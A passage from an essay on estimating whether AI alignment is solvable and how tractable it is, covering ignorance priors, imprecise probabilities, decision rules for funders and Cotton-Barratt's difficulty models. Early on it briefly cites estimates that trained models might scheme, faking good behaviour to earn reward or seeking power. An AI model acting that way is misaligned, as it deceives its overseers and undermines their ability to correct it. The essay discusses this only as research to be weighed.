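None of these counts measures how many solutions exist. Suppose only one of a lock's 10,000 combinations opens it. A random combination has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, but the lock can still be opened. Likewise, friendly goals could be extremely rare among possible goals even if alignment is solvable in principle, because solving it takes only one method that reliably leads to them.

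How rare aligned systems are can still affect how hard it is to find such a method. Suppose that one training run in 1,000 produces an aligned system and that people have a perfect test for recognising one. Developers could repeat the training until a system passed, which would take 1,000 runs on average. If the chance were one in 2^100, repetition would be hopeless, and developers would need a way to steer training towards the right goals. Without a reliable test or a way to steer training, even a chance of one in two would be too low, because half the systems would be misaligned and nobody would know which.

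An estimate of the chance of scheming doesn't give the chance that alignment is solvable either. Carlsmith's 25% is for models trained with standard methods, and other methods might do better or worse. If Belrose and Pope are right that the chance is 0.1% or less, scheming is probably a minor obstacle to alignment, but others remain. Carlsmith points out that a model whose only goal is high reward could also fake good behaviour to get it, and that a model that never games its training could still seek power.

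The ratio of bad goals to good ones may also matter less for difficulty than it seems to. In Carlsmith's example, there are 2^100 bad goals for every good one and each step of SGD can halve the possibilities, so selecting a good goal takes 100 steps. Squaring the ratio to 2^200 only doubles this to 200 steps. It matters more whether developers can make those steps favour the goals they intend, which they can't learn by counting goals.

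## Would a range of probabilities serve better than one number?

Every method so far requires someone to choose a list, a scale or a set of basic facts before assigning a probability to "solvable". Equal weights give "solvable" a probability of 1/4 on the list of obstacles, 2/3 on Anthropic's list and 9/10 on Martin's. A person with no reason to prefer one of these lists could keep all three numbers instead of choosing.

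Such a person has an imprecise credence, which is a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function gives a probability to every claim under discussion and obeys the usual rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls the set a "credal committee". A claim's lower probability is the lowest that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. With the three lists, the probability of "solvable" runs from 1/4 to 9/10. The probability of "unsolvable" runs from 1/10 to 3/4, because each member's two probabilities add up to 1.

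The set contains more information than the range. Suppose one member assigns "solvable by 2040" a probability of 0.1 and "solvable by 2100" a probability of 0.3, while another assigns them 0.6 and 0.8. The ranges, 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.8, overlap, but both members assign the later date a higher probability, so the person considers it more likely too. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) is less confident of someday finding a four-leafed clover than that a fair coin will land heads, and more confident of it than that pigs fly, but no exact number fits.

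The ranges ordinary people give still shift with the number of outcomes listed. But the proposal is about what people should believe, and a well-chosen set of probabilities might avoid the problem.

### Norton's argument against any single number

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, defends the principle of indifference and blames the paradoxes on the assumption that beliefs must be probabilities. His argument applies to the three-cell list: solvable by known methods, solvable only by new ones, and unsolvable. A completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief, I, in each. If we merge the first two cells into "solvable", the person is just as ignorant about the shorter list, so its two cells must also share one degree of belief. That degree is still I, because "unsolvable" appears on both lists. "Solvable" therefore gets the same degree of belief as each of its two parts.

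Probabilities can't work this way. If they did, I + I would equal I, so I would be 0, and the probabilities of the three cells would add up to 0 instead of 1.

Norton reaches the same result with a different argument. In Norton's example, we are waiting for a coded message about two claims, "land" and "sea". There are two code books, and a number that stands for a claim in one book stands for its negation in the other. If we learn that the sender used the other book, the message we took to be "sea" becomes "not sea". Someone with no information has no reason to change their degree of belief when this happens, so they must believe "sea" and "not sea" to the same degree. The same holds for every other claim and its negation.

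So far, one half for everything would fit. Norton adds that a claim can't deserve less belief than a stronger claim that implies it. Write [A] for the degree of belief in A. "Land and sea" implies "sea", and "not sea" implies "not both", so:

[land and sea] ≤ [sea] = [not sea] ≤ [not both] = [land and sea]

The chain begins and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal. If they were all one half, "land and sea", "sea but not land" and "sea" would each have a probability of one half, even though the probability of "sea" is the sum of the other two.

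Huemer objects that some lists of outcomes are better than others. Norton finds it far-fetched that a feature of one description would justify applying indifference to that description alone. Even if it did, he suggests, the paradox would return for someone who didn't know about that feature.

A serious problem with Norton's state of ignorance is that it gives the same degree of belief to "solvable in principle", "solvable by 2040" and "solvable by 2040 by a left-handed mathematician". Norton acknowledges that this state also resists Bayesian updating, the standard way to learn from evidence. Rinard reports an argument by Miriam Schoenfield that if one claim implies another but not the reverse, we should be more confident in the second, even without evidence. Anyone who understands the three claims above can see that they are not equally likely, so very few people are completely ignorant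 in Norton's sense.

Norton's diagnosis is still useful for spotting conclusions that no facts support. In a later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, he discusses Peter van Inwagen's argument about why anything exists. Van Inwagen argues that one possible world has nothing in it and infinitely many have something, so if all are about equally likely, the probability of there being nothing is zero. Norton calls this a fallacy, because no facts about how worlds come to exist justify the equal weights. The count that gave alignment a 1023/1024 chance of being solvable has the same form.

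### Walley's bag of marbles

The statistician Peter Walley (1996) wanted a model that starts from ignorance but can still learn. His example is a closed bag of coloured marbles. We don't know what colours it contains, so we can't list them in advance. He therefore required that conclusions not depend on how we divide up the colours.

The priors in the marble problem work by adding imaginary observations to the real ones, as the Jeffreys prior adds half an observation to each category. Suppose there are s imaginary observations in total and a share t of them are red. After n red marbles in N draws, the probability that the next is red is:

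P(red) = (n + s × t)/(N + s)

Ordinary priors fix t. Walley fixes only s and keeps every possible value of t, from 0 to 1. This is the imprecise Dirichlet model, and its limits are:

lower probability = n/(N + s), upper probability = (n + s)/(N + s)

Suppose we draw six marbles and one is red. With s = 2, the probability that the next is red ranges from 1/8 to 3/8, and Lee gets the same result in a software guide. This range doesn't depend on how many colours we list, whereas a uniform prior would give 2/8 = 25% with two colours, 2/9 ≈ 22% with three and 2/16 ≈ 13% with ten.

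Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains why the range of probabilities doesn't depend on how we list the outcomes. When we merge two colours, we add their real and imaginary observations together, and the total number of imaginary observations, s, stays the same. An ordinary prior uses one particular division of the imaginary observations among the colours, so a new list usually requires a new choice, whereas Walley's set of priors already includes every possible division.

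The width of the range is s/(N + s), so it takes s observations to halve the initial width. As s approaches zero, the range shrinks to the observed frequency, as with the Haldane prior. When s is very large, observations hardly narrow the range. Bernard suggests setting s to 1 or 2, partly because the resulting ranges include the answers of several standard methods. Choosing s is still a judgement, but it affects how fast we learn rather than what we believe at the start.

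In the earlier example of research problems comparable to alignment, after one problem proved unsolvable, the Jeffreys prior gave the next a 57% chance of being solvable with five levels of difficulty and 25% with two categories. Walley's model with s = 2 gives a range of 0 to 67% in both cases. After 100 problems, 60 of them solvable, the range narrows to 59% to 61%.

These figures require someone to choose comparable problems and classify them correctly. When statisticians extended the model to allow for mistakes in recording observations, the range for the next outcome stayed at 0 to 1 however much data they added, even if mistakes were very rare. This matters here because people often disagree about whether a research problem has been solved. For alignment itself, N is zero and the range is 0 to 1.

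### Why ignorance leads to the widest range

Any method that treats all lists alike must give every cell the range 0 to 1, as Walley's formula does, and that range rules nothing out. Suppose every cell on every list must have the same lower probability, L. On a list of k cells, each probability function gives every cell at least L, and the total is 1, so L can't exceed 1/k. We can always make the list longer, so L must be 0. If we then merge all the cells except one, the merged cell also has a lower probability of 0, so the remaining cell has an upper probability of 1.

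The philosophers James Joyce and Brian Weatherson saw using a range of probabilities as a solution to the puzzle of the cube factory. Each half of the edge-length scale and each quarter of the face-area scale can have the same range, 0 to 1, even though they can't all have the same single probability.

Rinard (2014), in *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability*, replies that a range of 0 to 1 is never rational, and proves that no narrower range will work. The proof also applies to the two-cell and three-cell lists for alignment. Suppose every cell has the range 0.2 to 0.8. Some member of the set then gives "unsolvable" a probability of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the two kinds of solution. But each of those must have at least 0.2, so their total must be at least 0.4. The same contradiction arises with any lower limit above zero. Rinard concludes only that the cube puzzle is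 no reason to prefer ranges to single numbers, not that we should give up ranges.

Anyone who thinks the probability that alignment is solvable runs from 0.2 to 0.9 has therefore used more than ignorance to choose those limits.

### Ranges that never narrow

Rinard's argument against the widest range includes the example of an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only a tenth are. Someone with no other information starts with a range of 0 to 1 for "all green". Each time a green marble is drawn and put back, the odds for each probability in the range are multiplied by ten, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The range is therefore still 0 to 1 after four billion green marbles in a row.

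Leaving out the two extremes doesn't help. A member of the set that starts at one in a trillion reaches about one half after 12 green marbles, but however long the run, some other member started so low that its probability is still tiny. Walley's model avoids this when predicting the next marble, because no member's starting probability counts for more than s observations.

A narrower range also avoids this problem. Suppose a discovery is ten times as likely if alignment is solvable as if it isn't. A range of 0.2 to 0.9 then becomes about 0.71 to 0.99. But Rinard considers any exact limit arbitrary, including the choice of 0.2 over 0.19, just as it would be arbitrary to pick the first shade on a colour chart that isn't definitely red. Rinard suggests using the limits only to exclude numbers. "From 0.2 to 0.9" would then mean that the credence is definitely not 0.1 or 0.95, and would leave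 open what it is within the range.

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* extends the difficulty beyond urns, to the view that the set should include every probability function compatible with the evidence. The philosopher Moss defends imprecise credences by appealing to global rules of rationality, which apply to the set as a whole and not to each function separately. Such rules could exclude a set that leaves a person unable to learn from evidence, even if each function in it is acceptable alone. They would also exclude the set that someone without evidence seemed entitled to.

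### When learning widens the range

Roger White published a different objection in 2010, based on a coin toss. His example can be adapted to alignment. Someone who already knows whether alignment is solvable takes a fair coin, writes the true answer on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side, and covers the original faces. You toss the coin and see the word "solvable".

Before you looked, your credence in heads was exactly 0.5. Now that you have seen "solvable", you know that the coin landed heads if and only if alignment is solvable. If your range for "solvable" is 0.2 to 0.9, your range for heads must become 0.2 to 0.9. If you had seen "unsolvable" instead, it would have become 0.1 to 0.8. You knew before you looked that either word would widen your range for heads, even though the coin is fair. Philosophers call this dilation.

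White thought this absurd. The alternative is to give "solvable" a credence of 0.5 because of the coin, but you learned nothing about alignment from the toss.

Defenders reply that you have learned something that ties the coin to a question you know little about, so your uncertainty about that question should carry over. Each member of the set also updates normally. One that gives "solvable" a probability of x gives heads a probability of x after the first word and 1 − x after the second. The two words are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. The objection also appeals to Reflection, the principle that you should already believe whatever you know you will come to believe. Moss defends imprecise credences on this point too.

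The reply works better for belief than for action. Suppose a bet costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Before anyone looks at the word, the bet has an expected profit of 10 cents. Someone who judges bets by their worst case would turn it down after seeing either word, since the chance of heads could then be as low as 0.2 or 0.1, depending on the word. This person would do better not to look, even though looking is free.

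### Whether to fund a project

Suppose a funder's probability for "solvable" ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, and a project costs $10 million. Suppose also that the project is worth $24 million to the funder if alignment is solvable, after allowing for the chance that the project fails, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of "solvable" is p, the expected profit in millions of dollars is 24p − 10. This is −5.2 at p = 0.2 and 11.6 at p = 0.9, and it is positive when p is above about 0.42.

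A worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest expected profit is highest. That figure is −$5.2 million for funding the project and 0 for keeping the money, so the funder keeps the money. A permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set, so it allows either choice. The rules would agree if the project were worth more than $50 million, because funding would be best under every probability in the set, or less than about $11 million, because funding would be best under none.

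The result changes if there is another project to compare. Suppose a second one, which prepares a lasting halt to advanced AI, also costs $10 million and is worth $24 million only if alignment is unsolvable. Suppose too that half the money buys half the benefit:

| Option | Expected profit at 0.2 | Expected profit at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 |
| Fund the alignment project | −5.2 | 11.6 |
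| Fund the halt | 9.2 | −7.6 |
| Fund half of each | 2 | 2 |

Under the worst-case rule, the funder now funds half of each project, which has an expected profit of $2 million whatever the probability. The permissive rule allows either project or the split, which ties for best when the probability is exactly 0.5. Neither rule allows the funder to keep the money, because the split has a higher expected profit at every probability in the range. A wide range can therefore give useful guidance when one option protects against both possibilities.

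Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no good decision rule works with imprecise credences. Suppose the funder hears about the two half-projects one after the other. Taken alone, the first could lose $2.6 million and the second $3.8 million. The worst-case rule rejects both, and the permissive rule allows the funder to reject both. A funder who rejects both ends up with nothing, although taking both has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. The funder can avoid this by judging whole plans instead of single offers, provided they know the second offer is coming. If they don't know, refusing the first is hard to call a mistake.

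Rinard (2015), in *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities*, answers Elga differently. If an action is permissible according to some members of the set but not others, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. On this view, there may be no fact about whether the funder of a single project ought to pay. That may describe the funder's position accurately, but the funder still has to decide whether to pay.

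### Does refusing a number hide one?

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, have argued about this in online forums. Those who favor a range use the example of pausing AI development. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, but it could also come too early, when models are still too unlike the dangerous ones, or slow only the careful developers. After weighing these possibilities, a person may be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to lower or raise the risk of catastrophe.

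A little extra evidence shows how having a range of probabilities differs from thinking two outcomes equally likely. Suppose an open letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, and that this growth is 1.1 times as likely if a pause would help as if it wouldn't. Someone whose probability that a pause would help was exactly 0.5 moves to about 0.52 and should now lean towards a pause. Someone with a range of 0.4 to 0.7 moves to a range of about 0.42 to 0.72, which still includes 0.5, so they still can't say which outcome is more likely.

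Critics reply that everyone has to act, and that people who refuse to give a number still act on an unstated one, often close to zero. They also point out that skilled forecasters who give exact probabilities for political events do much better than chance. Defenders of ranges answer that nobody has a comparable record of predicting the distant effects of AI policy. When the range doesn't settle a choice, they would rather decide on other grounds, such as a duty to stop present harms, than invent a best guess.

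The critics are right about single choices. A funder who refuses to estimate p, and so keeps the money when offered only the alignment project, does what someone with a credence below 0.42 would do. But no one number explains all the choices of a person who follows the worst-case rule. They act as if p were 0.2 when offered only the alignment project, and as if it were 0.9 when offered only the halt.

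Some people would keep the single probability and add a second number for how well-founded it is. Commenters on the forum post *On Having No Clue* suggest this for Scott Alexander's question about whether bloxors are greeblic. They would assign it 50%, like a coin toss, but with almost no confidence that 50% is a good model. One commenter notes that beta distributions can already express this, because some shift much more than others when new information arrives.

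The second number helps with learning, but a decision still needs an average over the possible values of p, and that average depends on whether the funder spreads belief evenly over probabilities or over odds. Spreading it evenly over probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9 gives an average of 0.55. Spreading it evenly over the equivalent odds, from 1/4 to 9, gives an average probability of about 0.76. If the alignment project were worth $16 million instead of $24 million, it would break even at 0.625, so the funder would reject it using the first average and fund it using the second.

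## How do estimates of alignment's tractability use ignorance priors?

A funder choosing between projects needs to know how much extra effort would change the chance of success. Effective altruists often estimate this with a framework that Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, created. The career-advice group 80,000 Hours sets out a quantitative version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which splits the good done by an extra dollar or worker into three factors:

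good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The factors are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition. Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem and doubling their number would solve 10% of it. The newcomers would solve an average of 0.01% each. If a full solution would save a million lives, each newcomer would save 100.

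*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) replaced a qualitative score for tractability with one based on the share of the problem that doubling resources would be expected to solve. Scores run from 0, for 0.01% per doubling, to 8, for 100%. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem gets the same score as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. If alignment is either solved or not, its tractability is therefore the probability that doubling resources would solve it.

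80,000 Hours says tractability is usually the hardest factor to score. For malaria, researchers can look at how many lives past spending saved. For problems that need new techniques, they generally have to rely on judgement, ideally by surveying experts. Nobody has a track record of solving alignment, so estimates of its tractability often start from a prior that expresses ignorance of how hard the problem is.

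### A threshold of unknown height

*Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) presents a series of models for problems like this. The first applies to problems that people need to solve only once and can't easily compare with others. Examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values, which some people consider part of alignment. By contrast, giving every child a laptop is also hard, but we could estimate the cost fairly well.

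The model assumes that effort achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, D, when it solves the whole problem. Since we don't know D, each extra unit of effort adds a little to the chance of success.

To make "we don't know" more precise, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of D should have a probability above 30%. The earlier log-uniform prior, from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, meets this condition because each tenfold range has a probability of 25%. If the prior ran only to 1,000, each tenfold range would have a probability of 33%, which would imply too much knowledge about D.

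Cotton-Barratt expects a reasonable person's prior to be a smooth curve on a logarithmic scale, probably with one peak, and too wide to be far from flat in most places. He therefore replaces the curve with a flat box between x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and y, the most that could be needed. This is a log-uniform prior, so the chance of success with effort z follows from the same formula as before, here with natural logarithms (ln):

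P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

The slope of this formula gives the chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem:

chance from one more unit at z = 1/(z × ln(y/x))

With x = 1 and y = 10,000, the 101st researcher-year has a prior chance of about 0.11% of being the one that succeeds, and the 1,001st has a chance of about 0.011%. The chance is a tenth as large because one more year is a tenth as large a share of the effort so far. Each doubling of total effort has the same prior chance of bringing success, ln 2/ln(y/x) ≈ 7.5%.

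The box is only an approximation, and knowledge of the problem can make it a bad one. For example, if every solution to alignment also needed 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, a smaller budget would have no chance. If we knew a slow method that is certain to work in 100,000 researcher-years, but not whether a quicker one exists, the prior would need a spike at 100,000.

### What failure does to the estimate

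Suppose researchers have spent z without success and would have recognised a solution. We then know that D is greater than z, so we cut off the part of the box below z and rescale the rest. The chance from one more unit becomes:

1/(z × ln(y/z))

After 100 researcher-years without success, the chance of success in the next researcher-year is about 0.22%, twice the prior figure, because half the prior probability has been ruled out. The chance of success in the next doubling, from 100 to 200, has also doubled, to 15%. It rises to 30% after 1,000 researcher-years without success and 100% after 5,000. This chance keeps rising as researchers fail because D can't exceed 10,000 in the model.

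Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had proposed it for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. If researchers have spent z without success, the chance that the problem takes more than d is:

P(D > d) = (z/d)^α

The number α controls how quickly large difficulties become unlikely. The next unit of effort has an α/z chance of success, and the next doubling of effort has a 1 − 2^(−α) chance, however long researchers have already failed. The chance for the next doubling is about 7% if α is 0.1, 15% if it is 0.24 and 50% if it is 1.

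We can't get α from the argument from units of measurement, which led to a density proportional to 1/D. That density corresponds to α = 0, which would give every future doubling a chance of zero. Cotton-Barratt hopes to estimate α from a broad class of problems that people have solved. But that class would leave out unsolved problems, which are probably harder on average, so the estimate of α could be too high.

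Cotton-Barratt mentions two other reasons why the Pareto form may not match our beliefs. It always leaves some chance that the next minute of work will succeed, even when we can see that a solution isn't close. It also assumes that the problem is solvable, and some problems are impossible.

### Leaving room for "unsolvable"

The box makes the same assumption. To remove it, let u be the credence that alignment is unsolvable in principle, and spread the other 1 − u over the box. The prior chance of success per doubling becomes:

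(1 − u) × ln 2/ln(y/x)

The ignorance prior on two outcomes makes u equal to 1/2, and equal weights for Olah's five levels make it 1/5. With the box from 1 to 10,000, the chance per doubling is 3.8% if u is 1/2 and 6.0% if u is 1/5.

Failure now has two effects. It rules out the easier values of D, and it makes "unsolvable" more likely. If researchers fail through a share f of the box's width, measured on the logarithmic scale, then:

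new u = u/(u + (1 − u)(1 − f))

One hundred researcher-years cover half the width, so f is 1/2. A u of 1/2 rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, and a u of 1/5 rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. These are the results for four of the earlier lists:

| List | Initial u | Prior chance per doubling | u after 100 researcher-years of failure | Chance for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three obstacles, plus "solvable" | 3/4 | 1.9% | 86% | 2.2% |
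| Solvable or not | 1/2 | 3.8% | 67% | 5.0% |
| Olah's levels | 1/5 | 6.0% | 33% | 10.0% |
| Martin's levels | 1/10 | 6.8% | 18% | 12.3% |

In every row, failure makes us more confident both that alignment is unsolvable and that the next doubling will succeed. Both can become more likely because failure mostly removes probability from easier values of D that the earlier effort would have reached. With an initial u of 1/2, the chance for the next doubling can't rise above 7%, even at the end of the box, because failure never rules out the possibility that no method exists.

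If we use the Pareto form instead, each failed doubling makes the next one less likely to succeed. With α = 0.24 and u = 1/2, the chance of success in the next doubling starts at about 7.7%. After ten doublings without success, u rises to 84% and the chance falls to 2.4%. Two people who start with the same u but use different forms can therefore disagree about whether a long run of failures makes another doubling more or less promising.

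### The scale matters more than the list

These calculations all treat equal stretches of log D as equally likely. Uniform priors over D and over speed, 1/D, give very different answers. Suppose again that D is between 1 and 10,000 and that researchers have spent 100 researcher-years without success. If we're certain that alignment is solvable, the chance of success in the next doubling is:

- **Uniform over D:** (200 − 100)/(10,000 − 100) ≈ 1%
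- **Uniform over log D:** ln 2/ln 100 ≈ 15%
- **Uniform over 1/D:** (1/100 − 1/200)/(1/100 − 1/10,000) ≈ 51%

The highest is about 50 times the lowest, whereas moving from the two-cell list to Olah's five levels only doubled the chance, from 5% to 10%. Someone estimating tractability should therefore worry more about the scale than about how many levels of difficulty to list.

Adding credence in "unsolvable" changes the comparison in a surprising way:

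| Uniform prior over | u = 0 | u = 1/5 | u = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| log D | 15% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 1/D | 51% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The columns show u, the credence in "unsolvable", before any work. A person with a uniform prior over speed expected a solvable problem to take only a few researcher-years. After 100 researcher-years without a solution, they must conclude that the problem is either unexpectedly hard or unsolvable, and if u started at 1/2, it rises to 99%. For a person with a uniform prior over D, 100 researcher-years is only 1% of the range, so they expected no solution yet and u hardly moves. Both people give the next doubling of work about a 0.5% chance of success, the first because they think alignment is probably impossible and the second because they think the work has barely begun.

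### Do most problems have similar tractability?

Some effective altruists argue that tractability varies much less than importance or neglectedness. If the baseline is a 10% chance of success per doubling of effort, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, for a 10% chance. Humanity could probably do better than that on most problems that are solvable at all. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by the next doubling, and people rarely find an important problem that easy. Most problems worth considering should therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline, a roughly hundredfold range.

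If this is right, someone who thinks one cause is 300 times as important as another can't easily cancel that advantage by saying the more important cause might be 100 times less tractable. They would need a specific reason to put the two causes at opposite ends of the range.

The argument has three kinds of exception. Returns to effort may be far from logarithmic, as when people haul away a pile of rubbish and each truckload removes about as much as the last. The problem may be unsolvable in theory. Or nobody may have a plan for solving it, which is one reason physicists don't work on teleportation.

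People disagree about whether the last two exceptions apply to alignment. Critics such as Großmann doubt that a general solution exists, and one commenter pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sees no promising way to approach the core of the problem. Someone who is 90% sure that alignment is unsolvable and uses the box from 1 to 10,000 would give it only a 0.75% chance per doubling, which is below the supposed range. The argument supports ordinary tractability for alignment only if we already think that it's probably solvable and that someone knows where to start.

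Another commenter asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. It nearly does when it uses the box. If a problem is certainly solvable and each doubling of effort has a 1% chance of solving it, the box must contain 100 doublings, so the hardest possible case must take about 10^30 times as much effort as the easiest. Hardly anyone's uncertainty is that wide, so a log-uniform prior rules out very low tractability before we look at the problem. Supporters reply that logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption for many problems, and that the narrow range follows from it.

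Cotton-Barratt's box rests on the same assumption. He has called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", which people can abandon when they understand a problem's structure. His example is developing and distributing a COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared, but doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million obviously wouldn't have brought a vaccine to billions of people. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a large difference.

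The commenters also disagreed about how much failure should lower an estimate. One considered a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem of unknown difficulty, and thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably still above 1%, because the student might find a trick. Another thought the chance could reasonably be lower if the student had tried every method they knew and couldn't learn new ones. The second commenter estimated that alignment researchers had put in at least 100,000 hours (20 people working 20 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for five years) without agreeing on a solution. Whether these researchers resemble the stuck student depends on whether they are still finding new methods.

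Neglectedness and tractability may also be linked. A problem may be neglected because people tried to solve it and made no progress, or because no organisation exists that could use the money. One commenter looked for charities that help people adapt to extreme heat and found none to fund. Such a problem would score higher in the framework for being neglected, so an estimate of its tractability has to account for why so few people work on it.

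The argument's own example of a very hard problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge proved it in November with the AI model Claude, in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. This fits the claim that a large enough increase in effort can solve even very hard problems. But we can't easily count the doublings of effort it took, because researcher-years don't measure the AI's work. Anyone who now applies the argument to alignment has the same difficulty.

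### Logarithmic returns in a whole field

Logarithmic returns can also be a real feature of a field. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many separate problems whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. If researchers start with the easiest, they solve about the same number of problems when total effort grows from 100 to 1,000 as when it grows from 1,000 to 10,000. If harder problems are about as valuable as easy ones, each doubling of effort produces roughly the same benefit.

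Returns are roughly logarithmic even when researchers don't know which problems are easy. In one of his examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers divide their effort equally among those still unsolved. Extra effort is about a quarter as productive after 1,000 units of effort as after 200, whereas exactly logarithmic returns would make it a fifth as productive.

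In such a field, the logarithmic pattern comes from the actual difficulties of the problems, just as the estimate for a well-tested coin comes from the tosses. For one problem of unknown difficulty, the pattern comes only from how we spread probability over the possible difficulties. Cotton-Barratt says that the law for fields fails when one discovery matters far more than the rest, and recommends using the single-problem model then. If alignment depends on one central breakthrough, we couldn't tell from a smooth record of smaller successes how far away that breakthrough is.

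### From a chance of success to a value

In a second model, Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, turns these chances into an estimate of how much good extra work does. For a solvable problem, someone will probably find the answer eventually, so the main benefit of extra work is to have it sooner. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, an extra unit of effort is worth about kB/z, where:

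k = p/ln(y/z)

Here p is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. Cotton-Barratt points out that the formula matches the three-factor framework, with B for importance, 1/z for neglectedness and k for tractability. Multiplying k by ln 2 gives the chance of success during the next doubling of effort. For example, if u has risen to 2/3 after 100 researcher-years, p is 1/3, k is 0.072 and the chance of success during the next doubling is 5%, as in the table of lists.

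A simpler version, in *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, replaces z with yearly spending. Its example is nuclear fusion, with spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and a 50% chance of success by the time total effort reaches 100 times its present level:

0.5 × 1,000/(5 × ln 100) ≈ $22 of benefit for each dollar

If success might take up to 10,000 times the present effort, with p still at 50%, the result falls only to $11, because ln 10,000 is twice ln 100. Keeping the limit at 100 times and lowering p from 50% to 5% cuts the result to $2.20. Cotton-Barratt concludes that errors in the guess about y matter little, while a very low p can make a problem intractable, as it does for a perpetual motion machine. A funder considering alignment therefore needs only a rough upper limit on difficulty, but has to take a position on whether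 a solution exists.

The formula fits fusion better than alignment. A fusion reactor that arrives ten years late is still useful, but an alignment method may be useless if it arrives after developers have lost control of a powerful misaligned system. The relevant question for alignment is therefore whether extra work would solve the problem in time.

finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, answers this with the same log-uniform box. Suppose the rest of the world will put in effort z₀ before the deadline, and additional work would raise the total to z₁. The work makes the difference only if D lies between them, and the chance of that is:

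ln(z₁/z₀)/ln(y/x)

If others will spend 100 researcher-years and a funder adds ten, the chance that the extra ten make the difference is ln 1.1/ln 10,000, or about 1%. With a u of 1/2, it is about 0.5%. A funder who treated a best guess of 105 researcher-years as certain would think the extra ten were sure to make the difference, while one who treated a best guess of 5,000 as certain would think they were worthless, although the chance is the same 1% in both cases. Replacing an uncertain difficulty with a single number can therefore make extra work look far too valuable or not valuable enough.

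finm recommends what he calls "moderate fatalism". People working on such a problem should expect that their own contribution probably won't decide the outcome, but a small chance of doing so may still be worth the effort if enough is at stake.

He also shows why estimating each factor separately can mislead. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two puzzles is in a box. One pays $1,000 but has at most a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. An hour's work is worth at most $1, since the large prize comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle. But multiplying the average prize, about $500, by the average chance of success, about one half, gives $250. Importance and tractability could be linked in the same way for alignment, if extra research matters most in the cases where the problem is hardest. Multiplying their averages would then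 overstate the value of the work.

### A bad method or a hard problem?

In the threshold model, it doesn't matter which methods researchers spend their effort on. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, each method is either valid or flawed, and only a valid one can succeed. The problem is either easy or hard, which determines how quickly a valid method produces a solution. When a method hasn't produced a solution, the solver can't tell whether the method is flawed or whether the problem is hard and they should keep going.

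Let v be the chance that any one method is valid, and let λ be the rate at which a valid method succeeds. The chance that a method has produced nothing after effort K is:

S = 1 − v + v × e^(−λK)

The first part, 1 − v, covers flawed methods, and the rest covers valid ones that haven't succeeded yet. If the solver has spent K on each of N methods, the chance of failing with all of them is S_H^N for a hard problem and S_E^N for an easy one. If h is the initial credence that the problem is hard, Bayes' rule gives:

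credence in "hard" = h × S_H^N/(h × S_H^N + (1 − h) × S_E^N)

Suppose v and h are both 1/2, and a valid method succeeds at a rate of 2 on an easy problem and 0.25 on a hard one. After one unit of unsuccessful effort on each of three methods, the credence that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 79%. But after 20 units on each, it falls back to about 50%. A valid method would almost certainly have worked by then even on a hard problem, so the solver concludes that all three methods were flawed, which is no evidence of how hard the problem is.

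How researchers spread their effort therefore affects how much they learn from failing. Three units of failed effort on a single method would raise the credence in "hard" only to 59%, compared with 79% if the effort were divided among three methods. A century of failed work on variants of one approach to alignment would be weaker evidence that alignment is hard than a century of failed work on many different approaches.

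The results differ if "hard" means impossible, so that even a valid-looking method never succeeds. In the same example, the credence that the problem is impossible rises to 85% after one unit on each method and 89% after 20, and it doesn't fall back. Ten methods tried thoroughly would raise it to 99.9%. Wu also proves that if hard problems might be impossible, there is a maximum number of methods worth inventing, whereas a solver who was willing to start should never stop looking for new methods as long as hard problems are solvable, however slowly.

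Wu finds that a solver who is unsure how hard the problem is should also go back to abandoned methods. If a second method fails, the problem looks harder, which makes it more likely that the first method was valid and needed more time. If the solver knew the difficulty from the start, they would never need to return to an old method.

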